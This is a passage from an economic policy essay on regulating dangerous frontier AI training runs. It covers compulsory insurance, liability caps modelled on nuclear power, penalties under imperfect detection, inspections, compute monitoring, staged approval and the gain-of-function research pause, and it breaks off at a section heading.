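McCluskey gave a 60% chance that an insurance requirement would work as a ban, though usually an incomplete one. The decline of light aircraft manufacturing in America suggests how liability costs could have this effect. Manufacturers delivered about 17,800 light aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed much of the fall on the cost of lawsuits. Recession and high fuel prices also contributed, but Congress responded to the complaint in 1994 by blocking most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old.

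McCluskey put the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%, but thought that worth having given the stakes. He may be too pessimistic about some of the outcomes, because a rule that delays only the runs no insurer will cover still achieves part of its purpose. The amount of cover is a more serious weakness. A developer that already has $100bn expects to lose $4bn on the 4% run whether or not it buys $100bn of insurance, so the requirement changes its decision only if it underestimates the risk. To stop the run through the premium alone, the government would have to require assets and insurance of more than $250bn. A $100bn requirement has far more effect on a small company that has a large computer.

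### Can anyone price the risk?

Insurers set most premiums from past claims, but there are no past claims for a catastrophe that has never happened. If an insurer cannot tell a training run with a 1% chance of catastrophe from one with a 4% chance, it has to charge both for the average risk, which stops both runs, as the government's $12.5bn fee did. But the developer of the safer run can get a lower premium by proving that its risk is lower. The insurer then acts like a regulator that approves runs, except that it loses money if it approves them too easily.

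Finding the money is a harder problem. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had roughly $700bn of capital at the end of 2024, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. If investors put up the missing $400bn for a year and wanted a return of 3% on top of the expected losses, the premium would rise by $12bn. That would stop the 1% run too, even if everyone agreed about the risk.

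The government could provide the insurance itself and charge a premium equal to the expected harm. But this is the same as charging a fee in advance, so officials would again have to estimate the risk. They would also be under constant pressure to set the premium too low, because future taxpayers would bear the loss.

### Texas oil wells

Oil and gas wells can leak into groundwater unless their owners plug them when production ends. A small producer can often avoid the cost of plugging its wells by going bankrupt. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what happened when Texas made that harder.

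Before 2001, many Texas producers could pay a small annual fee instead of posting a bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay the state if the producer does not clean up. A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond. A firm with up to 10 wells needed a $25,000 bond, a firm with up to 99 needed $50,000, and one with 100 or more needed $250,000. Insurers charged more to firms with weak finances or bad safety records. Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, so the rule reached some firms months before others. This let Boomhower separate the rule's effect from that of oil prices, which affected all firms at once.

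An earlier version of his study found that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately. The smallest 80% of those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4% on average. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water-protection rules, compared over the two years before and after the change, fell noticeably among small firms and hardly changed among large ones. The firms with the worst environmental records left the market, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production disappeared, but it may have been doing more harm than good.

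The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this difference between small and large firms. Large producers already had enough to lose, so the bond changed little for them. The Texas result is the best evidence that compulsory cover works, but conditions there were favourable because plugging a well is a routine job with a known cost, and insurers could look up each firm's record. Nobody has a comparable record for catastrophic accidents in AI training.

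The Texas bonds were also small. A $250,000 bond covering 100 wells comes to $2,500 per well, while plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A firm that abandoned 100 wells would save at least $1.75m even after losing its bond. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

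Companies can also transfer their obligations to a firm that will never fulfil them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that firms often transfer wells that earn little, and that these wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. Transferred wells later produce similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. An AI company could similarly train its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. An insurance requirement therefore has to apply to whoever trains the model, and the required coverage has to depend on the possible damage, not the company's size.

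### Nuclear power

The United States has required nuclear reactor operators to insure against rare, catastrophic accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would not cover the full damage from such an accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. At first, operators bought the $60m of insurance that was available and the government promised up to $500m more. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

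Today the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500m of private insurance for each site. If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158m per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25m a year, plus 5% for legal costs if necessary. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16bn. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about any further damage. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

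The scheme has never had to cover a catastrophe. Insurers paid about $71m after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and operators have never had to make the shared payments. The Fukushima accident in Japan shows how far the cap might fall short. Its operator has paid more than ten trillion yen in compensation (about $67bn at 150 yen to the dollar), roughly four times the American limit. Japanese law put no cap on the operator's liability but required only 120 billion yen of insurance, so the state had to lend it the money and take control of the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the American cap limits what operators pay without limiting the harm they can do.

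An operator that causes an accident owes no more per reactor in shared payments than one that does not, so its share gives it no extra reason to be careful. But every operator can lose money through another's mistake, so they all have a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company did not heed the institute's warnings about a plant, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

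*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this scheme to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for these events, which would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their cover on the developers. The law would cap the liability and require developers to insure against it.

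Trout expects insurers to overcome the lack of past claims as they did with nuclear power, by modelling how accidents happen and sending specialists to inspect. No single insurer could cover the risk alone, so insurers would have to pool their money. A pool has no competitors to copy its safety research or poach its customers, so it can afford to pay for research and press for stricter rules. This is plausible, but in the nuclear case engineers could describe the main ways a reactor might fail. Nuclear insurers also relied on a federal regulator with its own inspectors, so the safety record of American reactors does not show what insurance would have achieved without that regulator.

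Weil objects to copying the cap. He argues that it makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to make developers take the risk of catastrophe seriously. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability, and that a legal cap well above what developers own, with compulsory insurance up to that level, would make them pay for more of the risk than they do now. He suggests that a cap much above $200bn would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

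In the training example, a $200bn liability cap with full insurance improves matters by moving the dividing line from 10% to 5%. But the premium for the 4% run is only $8bn, so the developer still trains the model when it should do less. If the run is instead worth $30bn to society but only $10bn to the developer, the cap allows a beneficial run that full liability would stop. Trout relies partly on such wider benefits to justify keeping premiums affordable. His cap is therefore right only if frontier models bring the public large benefits that their developers cannot charge for, and a government would have to estimate those benefits as well as the harm.

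## Setting sanctions when violations may go undetected

A catastrophic accident is hard to hide, but a developer may finish an illegal training run without anyone outside the company noticing. In the training example, a $15bn fine stopped a run worth $10bn because the state collected it every time. If the state catches only one violator in four, the same fine costs the developer $3.75bn on average, so the run goes ahead. To deter the developer, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection.

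| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed | Can a developer with $100bn pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10bn | Yes |
| 25% | $40bn | Yes |
| 10% | $100bn | No, but only just |
| 5% | $200bn | No |

Once the chance of detection falls to 10%, fines alone cannot deter this developer. At 5%, a fine large enough to ruin it is no more of a deterrent than a $5bn fee it was certain to pay. If inspectors find the run early, they can also stop it, and the developer then loses the $10bn as well as paying the fine. The fine then has to exceed only $30bn at a 25% chance of detection, but still $190bn at 5%.

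### Fines, prison, closure and inspection

A large fine costs the state little more to collect than a small one. But courts sometimes convict innocent people, and Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, points out that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer would gain $10bn from an illegal training run, and the state catches 25% of violators but also wrongly convicts 5% of the developers that obey. With a $40bn fine, a violator expects to pay $10bn and a law-abiding developer $2bn. Obeying saves only $8bn, so breaking the law is still more profitable, and the fine has to exceed $50bn to deter the run. A company facing a fine that large will also spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists, which lowers the chance that it pays.

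Prison can punish people who would stay rich even if their company went bankrupt. It can also deter when a fine on the company cannot, because an executive receives only a small part of the company's gain. Suppose an illegal run would earn an executive $20m, and she would give up $600m to stay out of prison. At a 5% chance of detection, the threat is equivalent to an expected loss of $30m, so she refuses. But the company could change her mind by paying her another $10m or so, which is a trivial sum if it stands to gain $10bn. Prosecutors would also have to prove who made the decision and what they knew. And the threat does little to deter someone who has moved abroad, or who believes that a rival's model would be worse for the world.

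The threat of closure can deter a company more than a fine alone if its owners value it at more than it could pay. If shareholders value the developer at $300bn because of its prospects, a 5% chance of closure costs them $15bn on average, enough to deter the training run. But a government may hesitate to close the company if hospitals, banks and its own armed forces use the company's models, and the developer will know that. The trained model would also still exist after closure, and the engineers could work for somebody else.

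If inspections raise the chance of detection from 5% to 25%, the necessary fine falls from $200bn to $40bn, which the developer can pay. Stigler observes that societies come close to complete enforcement only for crimes of enormous importance, because police are expensive. Dangerous training runs are probably important enough, since stopping one run with a 4% risk saves society $10bn on average, which would pay for many inspectors.

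The state can also physically prevent a training run by controlling the inputs, above all specialised chips. But such controls burden everyone who uses the same chips lawfully, and they come too late for chips that companies already own.

### When every breach carries the same penalty

Stigler's other reason for restraint is marginal deterrence. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000.

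A ban with a single maximum penalty doesn't deter a developer that breaks it from choosing a more dangerous run. Suppose the state detects illegal training 15% of the time, and detection costs the developer its whole $100bn. The expected penalty is then $15bn, whatever the size of the run. A smaller illegal run is worth $20bn to the developer and has a 1% risk of an accident, while a larger one is worth $25bn and has a 4% risk. After the expected penalty, the smaller run leaves it $5bn better off and the larger one $10bn, so it chooses the larger, which raises the expected harm to everyone else from $5bn to $20bn.

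Cutting the penalty for the smaller run to $60bn would lead the developer to choose that run instead, because it would then leave the developer $11bn better off. But the cut would also lower the expected penalty from $15bn to $9bn, so a developer whose smaller run is worth only $12bn would now go ahead with it rather than obey the law.

The state can avoid this trade-off if it is more likely to catch the worse offence. If the larger run had a 25% chance of detection, the developer would expect to gain nothing from it and would choose the smaller one, even if the penalty stayed at $100bn. Stigler expects governments to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, and larger training runs are easier to find. But the risk of conviction also grows with the number of attempts. An offender with a 5% chance of conviction each time has a 40% chance of at least one conviction in ten attempts, so Stigler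 thinks criminals have a strong incentive to make a few very large attempts instead of many small ones.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, studied the case where the state monitors every level of an activity at the same rate but can vary the punishment. They found that the state should legalise some very minor acts. For more serious acts that still do fairly little harm, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm. A ban that applies only above some amount of computing power is consistent with the first finding, but a single maximum penalty for everything above that threshold conflicts with the second.

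If every violation carries the same maximum penalty, a developer that has already broken the law risks no further punishment by dropping expensive safeguards, continuing after a worrying test result or destroying records. A lower penalty for developers that stop and report themselves would help, although it might tempt some to break the law, knowing they could reduce their punishment later. None of this matters if the maximum penalty deters everybody, so a single penalty is most dangerous when poor detection weakens deterrence.

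### Why a ban can be easier to enforce than a price

A price on an activity can be harder to enforce than a ban. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer compare a special tax on Sunday liquor sales with a law against them. A shop can dodge the tax by recording Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector has to go through its books to prove it. To enforce the ban, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open. Neighbours can also report a shop that opens on Sunday, but they can't tell whether it has paid its tax.

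In one model, an enforcer gains something from each conviction, such as a better career. Proving a breach in court takes him the same effort under a tax or a ban, but finding one takes effort only under the tax. If his gain outweighs the effort of both finding and proving a breach, the tax is better because it drives out only the firms that do more harm than good. If his gain outweighs the effort of proving a breach but not of finding one as well, he doesn't enforce the tax and every firm carries on, but he still enforces the ban. If his gain doesn't outweigh even the effort of proving a breach, both rules fail.

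Take the earlier mix of training runs, half with a 1% risk and half with a 4% risk. If developers reported their risks honestly, a fee equal to the expected harm would again gain society $2.5bn per proposed run. But suppose an official values a conviction at $5m, while finding out that a developer has understated its risk takes $10m of effort and proving any breach takes another $2m. The official won't enforce the fee, so every run goes ahead and society loses $2.5bn per run. The official would enforce a ban, which only requires the $2m of effort to prove a breach, and society would break even. A reward of more than $12m per conviction would make the fee enforceable, but Glaeser and Shleifer warn that generous rewards encourage officials to bring bad cases and convict innocent people.

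The argument for a ban fails when the average training run does more good than harm, because doing nothing is then better than an enforceable ban. It also fails when violations are not visible. Anyone can see an open liquor store, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Companies may also find a way around a simple rule. When Mexico forbade its banks to borrow abroad, the banks did so anyway through complex swap contracts with Western firms.

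The argument is weaker against strict liability than against a tax, because a catastrophe would be evident without an investigation. A court may still struggle to establish whose model caused it.

### Certainty and severity

Evidence from ordinary crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*. Under Becker's condition, by contrast, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the punishment.

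The best studies of harsher punishment found modest deterrent effects or none. Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. The first group's arrest rate was about 20% lower, but preventing those crimes was probably worth far less than the extra imprisonment cost. Raphael and Ludwig found that much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, punishments become much harsher when offenders turn 18, yet Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at that age.

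More police, by contrast, usually meant less crime. In a randomised trial in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. When terrorism alerts increased the number of police around the National Mall in Washington, apparently by about half, crime there fell. Nagin thinks police deter mainly by being present before a crime, as a guard does, and found little evidence that faster responses or better investigations deter much.

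*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US Justice Department's research institute, NIJ, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. Being caught must still lead to something unpleasant, according to Nagin, whose research the summary draws on. He cites an experiment in which a credible threat of a short jail term got people to pay overdue fines. He concludes that making a long sentence longer adds little.

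Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals, many of them young, and a company with lawyers may respond more to the size of a penalty. The evidence also suggests that ordinary policing may do less to deter concealed offences. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Patrols deter crimes that a passing officer could see, but illegal AI training, like fraud, is easier to conceal.

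### Inspections and fines for pollution

Pollution is a closer comparison, because the offenders are companies and the regulator depends partly on what they report. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges every month, and regulators inspected each one about once a year. An additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, evidently because they had learned the regulator was willing to act. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect, and formal warnings and orders had no detectable effect.

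The two-thirds reduction was from a low level, since only about 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month. Regulators already knew about most violations from the mills' own reports, so the problem had been a lack of punishment. Employees who falsified those reports risked prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present. They could not rule out that some mills cut their discharges during inspections.

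More inspections achieve little if inspectors visit the wrong sites. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an Indian environmental regulator. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. According to the researchers' model, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator could visit all of them often, but finding undeclared sites would be harder.

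Inspectors also need a reason to tell the truth. An earlier Indian experiment, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), studied private auditors whom the plants chose and paid. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions. An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest.

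Graduated penalties do well in this literature. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives repeat violators of its air pollution rules higher fines and a special priority status. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated that without this escalation, the same total fines would leave pollution damage 164% higher. The figure comes from a model of how plants decide to invest, so it is less certain than an experimental result. Escalation also requires a first offence that society can survive, so it would suit late reports or refused inspections better than a training run that might cause a catastrophe.

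Gray and Shimshack's (2011) research review, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, found that enforcement reduces emissions as well as recorded violations. The survey *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* adds that deterrence cannot explain everything companies do. This is consistent with Becker, who allowed for the influence of a simple willingness to obey the law.

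### Finding a large training run

Researchers who study the control of computing power generally conclude that a determined government could detect the largest training runs, but that smaller ones would be much harder to detect. A frontier run needs many thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design most of these chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced ones, so governments can track sales. The data centres use as much electricity as a city and show up in satellite images and power company records. Hundreds of employees may know about a run, and any of them could report it.

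It is easier to find a data center than to find out what its chips are being used for. The same chips can train a model or run one for customers, and some training now consists largely of a model attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. Inspectors would therefore need access to records and a way to check them. Researchers have proposed chips that occasionally save snapshots of the model they are processing, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. Chipmakers would have to cooperate, and governments would have to make sure that nobody had collected a large stock of older chips without the feature. That could be hard, since smugglers have already moved restricted chips across borders.

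The bigger difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model, which works through problems step by step before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. Their models were much weaker than the best commercial ones, but satellite images would not have revealed the work.

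A ban based on computing power would therefore have to lower its limit over time, and each reduction would cover more sites and more users with lawful purposes. If the chance of detecting a forbidden run fell from 50% to 5% as a result, the fine needed to deter a $10bn run would rise from $20bn to $200bn. Smaller runs also cost less, so many of the people able to carry them out would have far less than $100bn to lose.

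## Deciding whether to test or wait before allowing the activity

A government that can find every training run still has to decide which ones to allow. It can postpone that decision and use the time to learn about the risk.

Delay has value because holding up a safe run is a much easier mistake to correct than allowing a dangerous one. The safe run can go ahead next year, though a year's benefits would be lost, but nobody can undo a $500bn accident. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Waiting has this value only if the government might learn something that would change its decision. If a test could show only whether the risk was 3% or 4%, the government should stop a run worth $10bn either way, so it shouldn't pay for the test.

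### Test, ban or go ahead

The $10bn run in the earlier example is equally likely to have a 1% or a 4% risk. Allowing it loses $2.5bn on average, while banning it gains and loses nothing. A perfect test that lets the run go ahead only if the risk is 1% is worth $2.5bn, so if the test and the delay together cost $1bn, society gains $1.5bn on average.

Real tests make mistakes. If the test passes a share f of the dangerous runs and fails a share g of the safe ones, the average gain in billions of dollars is

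1.5 − 5f − 2.5g.

A test that never fails a safe run is worse than a ban if it passes more than 30% of dangerous runs. A test that fails 20% of safe runs and passes 20% of dangerous ones is as good as a ban.

Testing can also be worthwhile when the run looks good on average. If the run is worth $14bn, the average gain is $1.5bn from going ahead without testing and $3.5bn from testing first. A regulator that approved every run with a positive expected value would approve this one too soon.

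If no test is available, the government may have to pay for research that could produce one. Suppose the research costs $100m a year and has a 10% chance each year of settling the question. On average it takes ten years and costs $1bn, which is also the cost of the test. But the benefits arrive later, so at an interest rate of 5% the gain falls from $1.5bn to just under $1bn. If the chance were only 4% a year, the research would cost as much on average as the answer is worth, and a permanent ban would be better.

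### The case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that can spread through a whole economy. The paper is partly a response to calls for a pause in AI development.

In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may be harmless, or it may lead to a disaster at an unknown date, after which it does more harm than good wherever it is used. Some sectors can then switch back, but others are stuck with it. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity by then. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

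A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss is the chance that the disaster happens soon, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the damage and lost output from then on. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, while the others wait until the chance of disaster has fallen further.

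In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors would be stuck, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. The table shows the policy their formula gives under these assumptions.

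| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

The better technology should spread more slowly after the first few decades. This is because faster growth also increases the eventual damage, and because society loses little by waiting for benefits that grow almost as fast as people discount the future. Neither reason depends on risk aversion, since the planner in the model considers only average outcomes. But the result holds only if the damage from a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits, and the estimates of 40 or 60 years depend on numbers that Acemoglu and Lensman admit nobody knows well.

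Companies that bear only part of the damage switch to the technology too early. The government can correct this by taxing use of the technology, with the tax equal to the expected damage that the company would not bear. The right tax differs between sectors, and eventually falls to zero if the perceived risk of disaster falls faster than the technology grows.

A single tax for the whole economy may fail because it delays every sector without changing the order in which they adopt the technology. Social media companies, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so they would be among the first to adopt it even if the damage to democracy was enormous. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest changing that order by barring only the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Some restriction of this kind always improves on doing nothing in the basic version of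 their model, and combining it with a tax generally works better than using either alone.

### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only when the technology is used. Researchers can find out in a laboratory whether a drug damages the liver, but it is much harder for them to learn there how a new social media algorithm will change people's behaviour.

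Suppose a technology brings benefits of $10bn a year for two years, and is equally likely to be harmless or to do $25bn of damage a year. Using it in the first year loses $2.5bn on average, but reveals whether it is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw a harmful technology, the second year gains $5bn on average. Allowing the technology at once therefore leaves society $2.5bn better off on average over the two years, despite the expected loss in the first.

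If a laboratory could settle the question during the first year at no cost, waiting would gain the full $5bn. If nobody can withdraw the technology once people use it, allowing it immediately loses $5bn over the two years, so the regulator should refuse to allow it. The recommendation has changed twice, although the benefits, the damage and the odds are the same.

Gans also finds a case for starting small when the decision cannot be reversed. Suppose the chance of harm is 42%, and the chance of noticing it in the first year equals the share of people using the technology. The first year still loses money on average, but starting at just under half scale gains about $0.8bn over the two years. The regulator accepts a small loss in exchange for information, and limits how much use of the technology it will be unable to reverse if it finds harm.

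### Why Gans ranks liability above bans

A second model, from *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), compares four ways of dealing with two rival technologies that may each be harmful. Liability after the fact does best, followed by a tax on use, a ban on use and a ban on research, though liability sometimes only matches the tax, and the tax sometimes only matches the ban on use.

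Suppose a technology does $15bn of damage and is worth $10bn today, but further research might make it worth $20bn. A ban on use gives researchers no reason to improve it. A $15bn tax also keeps today's version off the market, but allows the improved version, which would leave society $5bn better off. A ban on research is worst because it prevents the improvement while people keep using the harmful version.

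Liability has another advantage over the tax. Gans assumes that officials can tax or ban a technology only after it is proven harmful, while companies facing liability also take unproven harm into account. These companies therefore don't rush into the rival technology merely because its dangers are less well known. If officials could act before harm was proven, a tax on expected harm could do as well as liability.

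The ranking also depends on the harm being moderate. If the technology did $25bn of damage, even the improved version would not be worth using, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for prohibition. He allows for companies that cannot pay for all the harm, but in his main model the harm is never more than twice what an improvement is worth. In the training example, the accident would cost five times everything the developer owns, so the finding that liability usually works better than restrictions can't be relied on for an accident of that size.

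Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly about facts. Someone who thinks use will reveal the danger in time to withdraw the technology should usually want it adopted sooner, while someone who thinks the danger can be studied in advance but not undone should want to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and they leave the question to later work.

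### Approving first and withdrawing later

Regulators can also learn both before and after allowing an activity. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) study a firm that pays to test a product before selling it. Evidence keeps arriving after the launch, and the firm or the regulator can withdraw the product. Under the best policy, society should abandon the product if the evidence becomes bad enough during testing, introduce it if the evidence becomes good enough, and withdraw it if later evidence falls below a third threshold. Without regulation, the firm would sell the product immediately and never withdraw it.

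If the firm collects all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one leads it to choose all three thresholds correctly. But if the public also benefits, full liability makes the firm give up on testing too easily. Suppose the training run is worth $14bn to society but only $10bn to the developer, and a perfect test costs $2.8bn. Testing first would leave society $1.7bn better off. But the test result would be worth only $2.5bn to a fully liable developer, so it would abandon the run without testing. If the developer had to pay for only 80% of the harm, the result would be worth $3bn to it, so it would test and go ahead only if the test showed that the risk was 1%.

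Henry and colleagues also consider a regulator that can withdraw products but not make firms pay. A firm then keeps what it earns before withdrawal even if the product is bad, so it has more reason to keep testing than under liability. If tests are cheap, the firm also introduces the product on weaker evidence.

When a regulator must approve products in advance, a firm that pays nothing for harm may go on testing a poor product for too long in the hope of a lucky result. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend adding liability to approval when the wider public benefits are modest. When those benefits are large, firms test too little, so the regulator should drop liability and lower its standard for approval.

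They compare this with how drugs and aircraft are regulated in practice. American drugs take about 12 years to go from the first laboratory tests to approval, and liability plays a small part. Aircraft makers face less demanding approval but a serious threat of lawsuits. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. Two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, before regulators around the world grounded the rest. Discovering a product's dangers only after approval can do great harm, even when a regulator has the power to withdraw it.

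### When the activity is costly to undo

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator that can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it. They find that the regulator should refuse permission only if the activity is harmful on average and undoing it later would cost more than a certain amount.

In the two-year example with even odds, allowing the technology gains $2.5bn if withdrawing it is free. The regulator has a 50% chance of having to withdraw it, so a $5bn withdrawal cost cancels the whole gain. If withdrawal costs more than $15bn, the regulator will leave a harmful technology in place, because it would do only $15bn of net damage in the second year.

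This gives companies a reason to make their products hard to withdraw. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 with the approval of American and European authorities and then began to integrate the two services. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to undo the purchase, and lost in court five years later. A regulator that expects a company to make withdrawal difficult has a stronger reason to refuse at the start.

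The threat that a regulator will later withdraw its approval can also stop companies from starting worthwhile projects. A company may spend billions on something it then has to dismantle, while most of the benefits go to other people. The regulator could promise to compensate the company or not to reopen the decision, but the second promise would be dangerous if an AI model's risks became clear only after approval.

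### What fits a training run

Most of these models, like Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's two-stage rule, assume that harm builds up gradually and stops when the regulator steps in. But an accident during training could do all its damage at once, before anyone has applied to release the AI model. For such an accident, the cost of undoing the activity is effectively unlimited, so under Ottaviani and Wickelgren's condition the government should stop any run that is harmful on average.

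Developers can learn some things in advance. They can study smaller models, improve the security around a run and examine the new model at intervals during training. But a smaller model may lack the dangerous abilities, and a test realistic enough to reveal them may itself be dangerous. The perfect $1bn test is no longer worthwhile if it has more than a 0.3% chance of causing the $500bn accident.

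Approving the run in stages could limit this problem. Suppose the first half carries a tenth of the total risk and reveals whether that total is 1% or 4%. The government lets every run start but stops those with a 4% risk halfway, costing the developer $1bn each time. Society then gains $1bn on average, while a ban would gain it nothing. If the first half carries more than 20% of the total risk, the ban is better. Staged approval therefore needs early warning signs and inspectors who can stop the run in time.

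Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn more as time passes also needs care, because years without a disaster are reassuring only if somebody has been doing the activity that might cause one. If a ban stops all frontier training, nobody learns from the absence of accidents, and any new knowledge has to come from research on existing models.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

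Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Researchers use them to learn which natural strains might become dangerous. People fear that a modified virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic, which no regulator could undo.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let ten continue.

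The government used the time to commission a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, which identified the changes to a virus that would make an accident worse. But records of human error in laboratories were too poor to show how often accidents would happen, so the assessment could compare the risks of different experiments but not establish the absolute risk of any of them. In the training example, this is like knowing which runs are more dangerous but not whether the risk is 1% or 4%. Better accident records would have helped, and collecting them did not require enhancing a virus.

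The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review of experiments likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects went through this review in the following years. The pause produced a way to sort experiments, with fairly little disruption because it affected so few of them, but it did not determine the most important number.

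A broader review system was due to start on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the White House ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace it within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported that they missed the deadline, and quoted a former adviser on the drafts who saw no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, the government suspended 40 projects.

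The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists. Work that might fall under the ban can still receive money after an independent body reviews it. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

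The new policy therefore combines a ban with prior approval for doubtful cases. Which of the two applies depends partly on whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of producing a forbidden result, and officials will often have to judge that without good data. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

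The 40 projects remain suspended under the new policy. About half concern tuberculosis, which, as Huxiu notes, spreads slowly and is treatable.

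## Checking the penalties that frontier AI developers face today

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States fine developers for breaching narrow duties, mostly to assess risks, publish information and report accidents. Injured people can also sue. None of these laws forbids a frontier training run, as the proposed US superintelligence bill would, or requires a developer to get a regulator's approval for one.

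### What the EU can charge

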